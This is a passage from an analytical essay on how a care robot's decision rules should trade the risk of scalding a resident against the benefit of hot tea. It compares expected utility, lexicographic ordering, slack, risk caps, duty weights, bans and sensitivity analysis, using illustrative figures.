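A chain of small steps makes a stronger case for continuity. The outcomes could run from a cup of tea that is too cool, through a reddened finger, a blister, a scald, a deep burn and a burn that needs a graft, to death. Suppose that at each step the resident would rather take a 1 in 10 chance of the next outcome, and otherwise have a perfect cup, than be certain of the milder one. After six steps, she must prefer a 1 in a million chance of death to a cup that is too cool. To reject that conclusion, she has to name a step where she would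 refuse any chance of the worse outcome, even one in a trillion. If she names the step to death, she would accept some risk of a permanent coma for better tea but no risk of death, although many people think the two are about equally bad.

The argument replaces an injury with a gamble inside a larger gamble, so someone who rejects the independence axiom can resist it. I still find it persuasive, partly because continuity is such a weak requirement. A designer can make the acceptable risk as small as she likes by choosing a large enough finite loss.

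### Why an infinite loss fails

A designer who wants an absolute limit might still set the loss from a death at infinity. But every action carries some risk of death. The resident could choke on lukewarm tea, trip over the robot on its way to the kitchen, or have a stroke while it sits on its charger. If p is the probability of death and b is the benefit otherwise, then for any p above 0

EU = (1 − p) × b − p × ∞ = −∞

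The earlier conclusion that an infinite scald loss would stop the robot from serving tea holds only if refusing carries no risk. If the resident might then scald herself making her own, refusing also scores minus infinity, as does leaving the gas on. The robot can't rank the three options or tell a 1 in 10 risk from a 1 in a billion risk, so the infinite loss removes the caution it was supposed to guarantee.

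Software behaves the same way. In the usual number format, two values of minus infinity are equal, so a program that picks the highest-scoring action will typically take whichever comes first in its list. If the estimate of p is exactly 0, the program multiplies zero by infinity and gets an error value called "not a number".

The designer could instead rank actions by their risk of death and use everything else only to break ties. This produces a ranking, but two estimated risks will almost always differ at least slightly, so the tea would almost never affect the choice. The designer could also treat any risk below a cutoff, say 1 in a million, as zero. But if each cup carried a 0.9 in a million risk of death, every robot would ignore that risk, and about nine people would die over ten million cups. Assigning death a large finite loss avoids both problems.

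### A million cups

If the manufacturer's fleet of robots in the tea example serves a million cups, it will scald about 1,000 people with hot tea or about ten with lukewarm tea. Even with lukewarm tea, the chance that nobody gets scalded is only about 1 in 22,000. Hot tea still has the higher total utility in the model, about 799,000 to 598,000, because the better taste of a million cups is weighted more heavily than some 990 extra scalds.

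Many people think small benefits to many people can't add up in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because each person's complaint must be considered separately and no viewer's is nearly as strong as Jones's.

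In *Comparing harms*, Norcross (1997) considers a harsher case, in which a vast number of people will have minor headaches for another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. A consequentialist, who judges actions by how good their results are, must permit the killing if the result is at least as good as letting the headaches continue. Norcross accepts that enough headaches could outweigh a death. He argues that most of us already accept similar trades, since we reject a much lower speed limit for convenience even though it would save lives.

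Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, derives the same conclusion from two judgments that most people share. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. The second is that it is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million such headaches.

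Someone who agrees with Scanlon could reject the first judgment because one person faces certain death while each of the five million faces only a tiny risk. But that means preferring about five deaths to one. She could instead reject transitivity, but then her preferences would be circular. Or she could insist that a day's headache is less bad than a one in a million risk of death, which would be odd if she drives to a pharmacy for aspirin, since driving carries a small risk of death.

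Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, looks for a middle position. He adds up people's claims to be helped, but only those that are relevant to the strongest competing claim. A claim is relevant if someone could permissibly spare herself the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. She may refuse to become permanently bedridden to save a stranger's life, so enough people facing that harm can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

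Intermediate harms are a problem for this view. Enough lost hands might outweigh a death, and enough broken fingers might outweigh those hands, though no number of broken fingers could outweigh the death. A robot that compared these options two at a time would rank them in a circle. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on which others are available. Counterfactual utilities have the same drawback.

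Applying these views to the fleet also requires deciding when to measure people's claims. Before anyone is hurt, every drinker has the same prospects and values hot tea more than lukewarm tea. Afterwards, about 1,000 people have burns and the rest have enjoyed their tea.

| View | Judged by each drinker's prospects | Judged by what finally happens to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everything | Hot tea | Hot tea |
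| Compare only the strongest individual complaints | Hot tea | No tea |
| Add up only the relevant claims | Hot tea | No tea, if scalds are bad enough to make the pleasure of tea irrelevant |

The last column rules out even lukewarm tea, because its ten victims have stronger complaints than anyone who merely goes without. That seems too strict, since it would also forbid most driving. Scanlon himself allows people to run risks if they take reasonable care, because giving up all risky behavior would be too great a sacrifice. But someone then has to say how much care is reasonable, which brings back a rate of exchange between harm and convenience.

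Judging by prospects works well when every drinker takes the same gamble for her own benefit. It is less convincing when the harm falls on someone else. If carrying hot tea past toddlers scalds one of them per 100,000 cups, a million cups will scald about ten. Each child's risk was tiny beforehand, but none of them gained anything from it.

A designer can also use finite losses and still ensure that no number of cups outweighs a scald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of superiority is compatible with precise values. Suppose n cups are worth 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) and a scald counts as a loss of 200. The first cup is worth 1 and each later cup is worth 1% less than the one before, so the total never reaches 100. But after about 160 cups, another cup is worth less than 0.2, the expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 risk of a scald, so the robot stops serving hot tea at that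 risk. Someone who drinks three cups a day would reach that point in less than two months. If the formula counted cups across the whole fleet, the thousandth customer's tea would count for almost nothing because others had ordered first.

### Arbitrary coefficients

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), critics of ethical machines, describe in *Machine Ethics* a child-care robot that must choose between letting a child play and giving the child a sweet. The robot must weigh the pleasure of each option, along with education and health. They write that designers typically resort to "rather arbitrary coefficients" to combine these values in a weighted average. They also doubt that any instrument could measure the basic values in the formula, and ask whether electrodes could measure dignity.

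Génova and colleagues' charge is fair against Cloos's −800 for a fever or Pickering and Burnham's squared factorials, but it is weaker when a designer derives the coefficients from what the affected person would accept. Any consistent way of trading sweets against tooth decay also implies some rate, so a robot without written coefficients still uses implicit ones, which parents can't inspect. Génova and colleagues could reply, I think correctly, that consistency doesn't make a rate right and that calculation can't show which ends are worth pursuing. A child can't yet judge gambles with its own teeth, so the parents have to choose for it, and the formula only applies their judgment.

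The problem gets harder when more people are involved. In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) imagine a fire in a patient's home while guests are visiting. The care robot could give priority to its owner, consider everyone's interests together, or combine the two approaches. Pirni and colleagues see no single way to balance these interests.

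### What changes when a robot does the sums

Grau asks which objections to utilitarianism still apply when a machine does the calculating. He starts from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, instead of a girl with an 11% chance. A robot that maximized expected utility would save the girl only if her survival were worth more than about four times his. If the robot valued survival by remaining years and Spooner had 40 left (an invented figure), it would save the girl only if she had more than about 164.

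Spooner seems to object to the calculation itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a similar objection with the case of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves her only after working out that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". Williams thought such impartial reasoning cuts people off from the commitments that make them who they are. Grau argues that this objection loses its force for robots, because designers can build them without personal relationships or projects of their own. He also suspects it would be wrong to give a robot such commitments and then make it override them.

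The robot's owner, however, may want it to rescue her husband before a stranger, and she could reasonably feel betrayed if it didn't. Giving the robot no attachments of its own therefore doesn't settle whether it should act on hers.

Objections on behalf of the people affected still apply in full. Grau follows John Rawls, who argued that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons because it takes a principle of choice that suits one individual and applies it to a whole society. A gain for one person doesn't compensate another for her suffering, and it makes no difference whether a robot or a human violates someone's rights. Grau therefore rejects robots that treat people as utilitarians would, though he would let robots without individual identities sacrifice one another for the greater good.

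Rawls's point doesn't apply to much of the tea example, because when one adult drinks the tea and bears the risk, the robot is weighing benefits and harms within a single life. But if a toddler is at the table, a defender of rights can say that no amount of the adult's pleasure compensates the child. The utilitarian's best reply is that a right against every risk would keep the robot from boiling a kettle in the same house as the child. The defender must therefore set a level of risk below which the child has no complaint.

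### Taboo trade-offs

Many people find it offensive even to hear a price put on an injury. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues use the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred things. In one experiment, people read about a hospital administrator who could pay to save a dying boy or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought more of him for taking longer.

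A designer who writes down that a scald equals 200 cups of tea has deliberated about a taboo trade-off and left a record of it. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for an accident if the companies had weighed the cost of safety against lives beforehand. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to tune its robots by trial and error and never state the exchange rate between harms and conveniences, though that makes a bad rate harder to find.

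Defenders of Raz's view can argue that the outrage protects something valuable, because people who get used to pricing each other's injuries may start to treat them as an ordinary business expense. Opponents can reply that people who refuse to look at a trade-off still make it, and may accept more scalds than they would if they saw the figures. Given both concerns, the manufacturer can describe the danger to the resident as a risk per cup, which will offend her less than a price would, but it should also tell her how many scalds to expect in a year.

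## Decision rules that keep harm and benefit apart

A manufacturer could avoid deciding how many cups of tea outweigh a scald by having its robot score every action separately for harm and benefit, and never add the two scores. The robot then needs another way to choose when the safest action isn't the most useful one. The table gives both scores for the tea example. In the benefit score, a scald still cancels the benefit of the tea but no longer subtracts 200.

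| Action (illustrative figures) | Chance of a scald | Expected benefit, in cups of hot tea |
|---|---|---|
| Serve hot tea | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Serve lukewarm tea | 1 in 100,000 | just under 0.6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

### Harm first, benefit second

A lexicographic rule works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. The robot picks the action with the lowest chance of a scald and considers benefit only to break a tie, such as between serving the same tea in the resident's favorite mug and serving it in a plain one. Refusing is the only action with no chance of a scald, so the robot refuses.

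A designer who adopts this rule gives up the continuity axiom but can keep the other three. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have expected utilities, except that each utility may be a list of numbers, compared in order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to MDPs. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Two numbers are then enough. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). Averaging by probability gives

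Hot tea: (−0.001, 0.999)

Lukewarm tea: (−0.00001, 0.6)

Refusing: (0, 0)

and refusing wins on the first number. Unlike an infinite loss, which gives every risky action the same score, these pairs still distinguish a large risk from a small one. If the resident would respond to a refusal by pouring her own tea, at the earlier risk of 1 in 500, refusing scores −0.002 for harm, the worst of the three, and the robot serves lukewarm tea. A designer whose model stops at the refusal would miss this and send her to the kettle.

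The rule protects the resident from every avoidable scald by the robot, however much benefit is lost. Over 1,000 requests, refusing prevents one scald and loses the benefit of 999 cups, and the robot would still refuse if the tea were a million times as good. Adding more kinds of harm makes this worse. If deaths come first, burns second and tea third, the robot will accept a certain burn to lower the risk of death by one in a billion. If all injuries share one category, the robot treats a blister like a death. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases where the goals can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

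This rule doesn't need an exchange rate between harm and benefit, but the designer still has to set a threshold for what counts as unsafe. If a reddened finger counts, the robot will hardly do anything in a kitchen. If only deep burns count, the designer has to subtract the harm of blisters from the benefit of making tea, which requires an exchange rate again.

### Allowing some slack

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) call a strict ordering of goals too rigid, because it forbids accepting even a minimal risk for a large gain. They add slack, which is how far the robot may fall short of the best possible result on its first goal to do better on the second. If the first goal is to avoid harm, the robot finds the lowest achievable chance of harm, discards every action whose chance of harm exceeds that by more than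 the slack, and picks the most beneficial action that remains.

With a slack of 1 in 10,000, the tea robot rules out hot tea, leaving lukewarm tea or refusal, and serves the tea lukewarm. With a slack of 1 in 500 it would serve hot tea, and with a slack of 1 in a million it would refuse. Someone therefore has to choose the slack, which people may find easier to state than a utility. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveler who wants to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest route would allow. But the number of choices grows with the number of goals. In Skalse, Hammond and colleagues' *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), every goal except the last has its own slack.

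Wray and colleagues also let the order of goals depend on the situation. They used street maps of parts of ten cities to simulate a car that can drive itself only on larger roads. Saving time came first, with ten seconds of slack, when the driver was alert, and sparing the driver effort came first when the driver was tired. In their Boston example, the car took a more direct route with an alert driver and, with a tired one, a longer route that it could drive by itself. A tea robot could similarly put safety first when the resident's hands are shaking and allow more slack on other days.

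Slack is harder to apply when a task has many steps, because the robot could use up a little of it at each one. To keep the total shortfall within a slack of δ, Wray and colleagues limit the shortfall from any single action to

η = (1 − γ) × δ

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. If γ is 0.99, each action gets 1% of the slack. A total slack of 1 in 10,000 then allows a single action to add only a 1 in a million chance of a scald. Handing over lukewarm tea adds 1 in 100,000, so the robot refuses, although serving it would use only a tenth of the total. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that slacks small enough for the method's guarantees are generally too tight to express what users want.

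Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, point out that limiting each action separately can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their program applies the slack to the whole task instead. It first minimizes harm, ignoring benefit, and adds the slack to that minimum. It then maximizes benefit while keeping total harm below the sum. With the tea figures, this lets the robot hand over the lukewarm cup.

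### A cap on harm

A designer can also set the limit directly. A constrained MDP has one reward function to maximize and others whose expected totals must stay within stated limits. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. For the tea robot, the reward would be the benefit of the tea, and scalds would be limited to, say, one in 10,000 cups.

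In the original example, this cap has the same effect as a slack of 1 in 10,000, because refusing carries no risk. The two rules differ when every action is risky. Suppose the robot's gripper is worn, so that even lukewarm tea scalds 1 drinker in 5,000, and if the robot refuses, the resident will pour her own tea at a risk of 1 in 500. The cap rules out every action, but the slack still permits lukewarm tea. A robot with a cap therefore needs a fallback, like Geisslinger and colleagues' rule for a car with no path below its cap.

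With the gripper in good order, hot tea is ten times over the cap, so the robot serves lukewarm tea. That uses only a tenth of the permitted risk. If the robot may choose at random, it can use the rest by serving some cups hot. Let q be the share of hot cups. The average risk reaches the cap when

q × 0.001 + (1 − q) × 0.00001 = 0.0001

which gives q = 1/11. Serving one cup in 11 hot raises the average benefit from 0.600 to 0.636.

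The resident may well object if the robot chooses the temperature of her tea at random. Szepesvári notes that randomizing is hard to defend in many applications, including self-driving cars, because it raises questions of accountability. But in constrained problems, the best policy that doesn't randomize may be far worse than the best one that does. Even checking whether any policy that doesn't randomize meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

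A cap on average risk can also make the robot's choice about tea depend on unrelated requests. Suppose only one request in 11 is for tea and the rest, such as fetching a newspaper, carry no risk of a scald. If the cap applies to the average request, the robot can serve every cup hot, because the average risk is 1 in 11,000. If the resident stopped making the other requests, she would get her tea lukewarm. This violates the independence axiom, since adding the same harmless errands to both options reverses the choice between them. Shakerinava and colleagues show that lexicographic rules avoid this problem. Under mild conditions, an MDP with such a rule has a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting state. A designer who wants a cap can apply it to each cup separately, but the robot then has to serve every cup lukewarm.

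### The price hidden in a cap

The cap makes no mention of how many cups a scald is worth, but the number can be worked out from the robot's choices. Over 1,000 cups, always serving hot tea gives a benefit of 999 and one scald on average. The mixture gives a benefit of about 636.3 and a tenth of a scald. The robot therefore gives up the benefit of 362.7 cups to prevent nine tenths of a scald:

362.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 403 cups per scald

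A robot that maximized expected utility would serve every cup of tea hot at a scald loss just below 403 and every cup lukewarm at a loss just above it. A designer who chose a cap because she thinks scalds and tea have no common scale has thus accepted a rate of 403 to 1 without stating it.

The implied price depends on the available actions as well as the cap.

| Cap on scalds per cup (illustrative) | Best policy if the robot may randomize | Implied price of a scald |
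|---|---|---|
| Looser than 1 in 1,000 | Always hot tea | 0, because the cap has no effect |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Some hot tea, some lukewarm | about 403 cups |
| Tighter than 1 in 100,000, but above 0 | Some lukewarm tea, some refusals | about 60,000 cups |

Tightening the cap from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 leaves the implied scald loss at 403 cups, but tightening it again to 1 in 200,000 multiplies that loss by about 150. Few committees that set a cap would expect such a jump. If the robot can't randomize, the cap implies only a range for the loss, because always serving lukewarm tea is best at any scald loss between about 403 and 60,000 cups.

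The same cap can also imply different values for preventing a scald in different homes. Suppose a second resident likes lukewarm tea nearly as much as hot, valuing it at 0.9 instead of 0.6. Her robot also serves one cup in 11 hot, but it gives up much less benefit for each scald it prevents, so the implied value is only about 100 cups. Allowing one more scald in the first home and one fewer in the second would keep the total the same and add the benefit of about 303 cups. A defender of the cap can reply that equal protection for both residents matters more than the extra benefit. That is reasonable for risks that other people impose, but less convincing when each resident drinks her own tea and could have set her own limit.

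The usual methods for solving constrained problems still calculate how much benefit would offset each harm. They multiply each constrained reward by a number called a Lagrange multiplier and add the result to the main reward. Szepesvári describes the multipliers as "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. For the tea robot, the program would raise the multiplier while scalds exceed the cap and lower it while they are below, until it settles at about 403. But the multiplier can't replace the cap. At that value, hot and lukewarm tea score equally, so a robot that used only the multiplier could serve every cup hot and exceed the cap tenfold. The robot also has to serve hot and lukewarm tea in the right proportions.

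The multiplier is a useful check. After training, the designer can look at it and ask whether avoiding one scald is worth giving up 403 cups. A designer who based the cap on the safety record of careful human carers can fairly say that they never assigned a value to a scald. Even so, a multiplier of 60,000 would suggest that the cap is much stricter than they realized, or that the robot lacks a safer way to do the job.

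### Scoring duties

Some designers of care robots score how far each action satisfies or violates a set of duties. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that we have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a more pressing one overrides it. In medicine, the usual list includes respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence (not harming) and beneficence (doing good).

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson use cases to settle conflicts between duties. Their program learns a rule from examples with an agreed answer and applies it to new cases. They took the same approach with a small eldercare robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) summarizes the consensus that the Andersons find in medical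 ethics. A health worker should challenge a patient's decision only if it is less than fully autonomous and either violates non-maleficence at all or severely violates beneficence. This rule sets a threshold for each duty and does not add the violations together.

Pontier and Hoorn use weights instead. Their program scores each action from −1 to 1 on each duty and calculates

M = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

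They tested it on six cases from a 1989 book on medical ethics. In each case, a patient refuses treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In one, a patient with a life-threatening infection refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicines. Trying again counts as half a violation of his autonomy and fully satisfies the other duties, so it scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76, and accepting scores −0.76. The ethicists also recommend trying again.

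The formula fails when the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. His decision is fully autonomous, so the ethicists would accept it, but accepting the refusal scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26 and trying again scores 0.76. Pontier and Hoorn therefore add 2 points to any action that fully satisfies autonomy. With that addition, the program's choices match the ethicists' in all six cases.

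Different weights wouldn't have helped. If autonomy has a weight of 1, the religious case requires the other two weights to add up to less than 0.75. In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he is convinced that he doesn't have cancer. The ethicists would try again to change his mind, and matching that answer requires the same two weights to add up to more than 1. This supports the Andersons' view that fixed weights can't capture how duties relate. It also makes the agreement on six cases weak evidence, because the designers added the extra rule to fit one of them.

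Cases that differ in important ways can also get the same scores. Pontier and Hoorn point out that a request for active euthanasia would get the same scores as the religious refusal, although many countries allow such refusals and forbid active euthanasia. The program also counts one death twice when the patient with the infection is left to die, because it records a full violation of both non-maleficence and beneficence.

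To apply the formula to a request for hot tea, a designer has to turn probabilities into duty scores. The invented scores below cover the same resident making the request when she is clear-headed and when a new drug has confused her. In the second case, her request expresses her wishes less fully.

| Action | Autonomy, clear-headed / confused | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Total, clear-headed | Total, confused |
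|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve hot tea | 1 / 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 + 2 = 2.89 | 0.09 |
| Serve lukewarm tea | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Refuse | −0.5 / −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

The robot serves hot tea when she is clear-headed and lukewarm tea when she is confused. None of the earlier rules makes this distinction unless the designer builds it in, and making it is the main attraction of scoring duties. But the 2 extra points protect her choice almost regardless of the risk to her safety. If hot tea were nearly certain to scald her, so that it scored −1 on both other duties, its total would still be 1.74 and the robot would still serve it. The method also doesn't determine whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scald should score −0.5 or −0.01, so the designer needs a rule for converting risks to scores as well as the weights.

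The extra points also make the choice depend on a sharp cutoff. If the religious patient's autonomy scored 0.99 instead of 1, he would lose the 2 points and the program would challenge his refusal. Pontier and Hoorn themselves question whether any patient is fully autonomous.

A later version, described in *Moral Coppélia* by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, measures autonomy in more detail. It multiplies a person's freedom from interference by their ability to make a considered choice. That ability is the product of three scores from 0 to 1 for information, cognitive functioning and reflection, so someone who scores 0.9 on all three has an ability to choose of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A robot that told the resident the risk of a scald would raise her information score, and her request would then carry more weight. But multiplying makes a perfect score very rare, so the bonus for full autonomy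 would almost never apply if the designer kept it.

Pontier and colleagues used the answers of 153 people in a criminal justice experiment to test a version that also models emotion and personality. They tuned it on half of the data, and it predicted the other half better than any of its parts did alone. That suggests the model captures something about how people decide whether to commit a crime. The experiment didn't test whether the model can identify the right decision, which a care robot has to do.

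### Banning the task

The simplest way to avoid weighing a scald against tea is to forbid the robot to handle hot drinks. A ban doesn't depend on risk estimates, which can be badly wrong. Suppose hot tea actually scalds one drinker in 50 rather than the estimated one in 1,000. A capped robot that serves one cup in 11 hot would then scald people about 18 times as often as its cap allows, while a robot under the ban would be unaffected. A ban is also easier to test, since an inspector needs only a thermometer and a list of forbidden items.

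Manufacturers already publish some limits of this kind, though a weight limit may reflect what the motors can do as much as what is safe. 1X's product page for its home robot, *NEO*, lists a carrying limit of 55 pounds (25 kg) and an arm payload of 18 pounds (8 kg). A full electric kettle weighs about 6 pounds, so neither limit would keep the robot away from boiling water. The designer needs a separate rule about temperature for that.

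If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely, rather than leave the chore undone. A manufacturer could handle hot drinks the same way, but the employee would have to judge whether serving the drink was worth the risk.

A ban gives up the benefit of every cup it forbids, including the safe ones. With the example's figures, forbidding hot tea but allowing lukewarm tea makes sense only if a scald is at least as bad as losing about 403 cups. Forbidding all tea makes sense only if a scald is at least as bad as losing about 60,000 cups. The manufacturer may still prefer a ban because it doesn't trust the figures. It should also find out what its customers do instead, because a resident who pours her own hot tea may get scalded more often, even if the robot never scalds anyone.

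A ban on serving hot drinks still needs a temperature limit that the robot can check. A limit of 60°C would rule out most freshly made tea, including cups that the resident could drink safely after a few minutes' wait. A limit of 85°C would allow tea at its usual serving temperature, which is hot enough to burn her deeply.

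## How changing the numbers changes what the robot does

Raising the temperature limit in a ban from 60°C to 85°C changes which cups the robot may serve, but changing a utility may have no effect. In the tea example, a designer could raise the loss assigned to a scald from 200 to 400 and the robot would still serve every cup hot, but raising it from 400 to 410 would make the robot serve every cup lukewarm. The designer therefore needs to find the switch points, the values at which the best action changes.

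### Two switch points

Let L be the loss from a scald, measured in cups of hot tea. The expected utilities are then

Hot tea: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L

Lukewarm tea: 0.99999 × 0.6 − 0.00001 × L

Refusing: 0

Hot tea scores higher when L is small, but it scalds 100 times as often, so each increase in L lowers its score 100 times as much. The two kinds of tea tie when

0.999 − 0.001L = 0.599994 − 0.00001L

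0.399006 = 0.00099L, so L ≈ 403

Above that, lukewarm tea is best until its expected utility falls to 0, the value of refusing:

0.599994 = 0.00001L, so L ≈ 60,000

| Loss from a scald, in cups (illustrative) | Best action | Average scalds per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 403 | Serve hot tea | 1,000 |
| About 403 to 60,000 | Serve lukewarm tea | 10 |
| Above about 60,000 | Refuse | 0 |

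The six exchange rates worked out earlier from dollars and minutes of health range from 200 to 14,200 cups per scald. Two of them lead to hot tea, four lead to lukewarm tea, and none leads to a refusal. A designer who can't decide between 1,000 and 14,200 can leave the matter open, because the robot serves lukewarm tea at both rates, but the choice between 200 and 454 needs more work because it determines whether the tea is hot or lukewarm.

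If a cup is worth five minutes of full health, the scald's 2,016 minutes equal 403.2 cups, which is almost exactly the first switch point. Lukewarm tea then scores higher by 0.00016 of a cup, or about a twentieth of a second of full health. If the burn healed in 13 days instead of 14, the robot would choose hot tea.

Near a switch point, the two actions have almost the same expected utility, so choosing the wrong one loses very little by the model's measure. But the choice can still make the difference between 1,000 scalds per million cups and ten. A designer who doubts her figures could reasonably have the robot choose the safer action when the two are nearly tied.

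The second switch point, at 60,000, depends on what happens after a refusal. If the resident then makes her own hot tea, at the earlier risk of 1 in 500, refusing has an expected utility of 0.998 − 0.002L instead of 0. That is lower than the expected utility of the robot's hot tea at every value of L, so refusing is never the best action and the switch point disappears.

### When the probability is wrong

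Suppose that hot tea actually scalds one drinker in 10,000, not one in 1,000. Its expected utility becomes 0.9999 − 0.0001L, and it now ties with lukewarm tea when

0.399906 = 0.00009L, so L ≈ 4,440

The switch point has risen about elevenfold. It would have risen tenfold if the risk from lukewarm tea had fallen in the same proportion. The first switch point is roughly the difference in quality between the two kinds of tea, 0.4, divided by the difference in their risks. Overestimating the risk tenfold therefore has about the same effect as setting the loss ten times too high. A designer who values a cup at two minutes of health, and so a scald at 1,008 cups, will have the robot serve lukewarm tea if she believes the first estimate and hot tea if she believes the second.

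The robot's records can correct an error in the probability of a scald, but no count of scalds can show that a loss of 200 should have been 2,000. If hot tea scalded one drinker in 1,000, the chance of serving 3,000 cups without a scald would be only about 5%, so a record that long with no scalds is good evidence that the risk is lower. One robot serving three cups a day would need almost three years to build up such a record, but a fleet of 1,000 would need one day. The fleet would need ten days to gather good evidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

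### One number at a time, then two

Economists and engineers check a model's conclusions by sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the recommended action changes. In a one-way analysis, they change one input and keep the others fixed. For example, the US Department of Transportation tells analysts to repeat their calculations with a higher and a lower value of a statistical life. The table shows a one-way analysis of the original tea figures, with a scald loss of 200.

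| Number changed | Original value (illustrative) | Hot tea stops being best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a scald | 200 | Above about 403 |
| Scald risk of hot tea | 1 in 1,000 | Above about 1 in 500 |
| Value of lukewarm tea | 0.6 | Above about 0.80 |
| Scald risk of lukewarm tea | 1 in 100,000 | Never |

The last row shows that the robot would still serve hot tea even if lukewarm tea never scalded anyone, so the designer doesn't need to measure how often it does. This holds only near the original figures. If the loss were 50,000, the robot would be choosing between serving lukewarm tea and refusing, and the risk from lukewarm tea would be the first thing to measure.

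The third row may be the easiest to check, because the robot can ask the drinker. Some people don't mind lukewarm tea. If a drinker gives it a value of 0.85, the robot should serve it lukewarm, even though the loss from a scald is still 200.

One-way analysis can make a choice look more robust than it is, because several inputs may be wrong at the same time. The robot still serves hot tea if only the loss changes, from 200 to 300, or if only the risk changes, to 1 in 700. If both change, hot tea scores 0.570 and lukewarm tea 0.597, so the robot serves lukewarm tea.

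A two-way analysis changes two inputs at once and records the best action for each combination.

| Loss from a scald (illustrative) | Hot tea scalds 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hot | Hot | Hot |
| 200 | Hot | Hot | Lukewarm |
| 2,000 | Hot | Lukewarm | Lukewarm |
| 20,000 | Lukewarm | Lukewarm | Lukewarm |
| 200,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The boundary between hot and lukewarm tea runs diagonally because the choice between them depends roughly on the product of the loss and the risk. Hot tea is best when that product is below about 0.4. The boundary between lukewarm tea and refusing is horizontal because it depends on the risk from lukewarm tea, which stays at 1 in 100,000.

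With five or six uncertain inputs, a table of every combination becomes unreadable. The designer can instead draw thousands of random sets of plausible values and count how often each action is best. If hot tea is best in 95% of the draws, the choice is fairly robust. If it is best in 55%, she should look for the input that, if known more precisely, would show which action is best.

### Multiplying by ten, and choosing a unit

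Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the robot's choice. Hot tea then scores 7.99, lukewarm tea 5.98 and refusing 0, so the robot still serves hot tea. If only the loss from a scald is multiplied by ten, that loss passes the first switch point and the robot serves lukewarm tea.

The choice of unit starts to matter when the designer isn't sure of the exchange rate and wants the robot to take several possible rates into account. One rule for doing this is minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. An action's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best action's under the same assumptions. The designer calculates each action's regret under every assumption she takes seriously, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose she thinks the loss from a scald could be anything from 200 to 14,200 cups.

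| Action (illustrative figures) | Regret if the loss is 200 | Regret if the loss is 14,200 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve hot tea | 0 | 13.66 | 13.66 |
| Serve lukewarm tea | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Refuse | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

An action's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so only the two ends need checking. The robot serves lukewarm tea because doing so gives up at most a fifth of a cup's worth of pleasure each time, while hot tea could be a very bad mistake.

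With this rule, she doesn't have to say how likely each loss is, but the extremes have a lot of influence. In a choice between hot and lukewarm tea, the rule has the same effect as using the midpoint of the range. If the range is 200 to 600, the midpoint is 400 and the robot serves hot tea. If the top of the range rises to 620, the robot serves lukewarm tea instead, even if nobody thinks 620 is likely.

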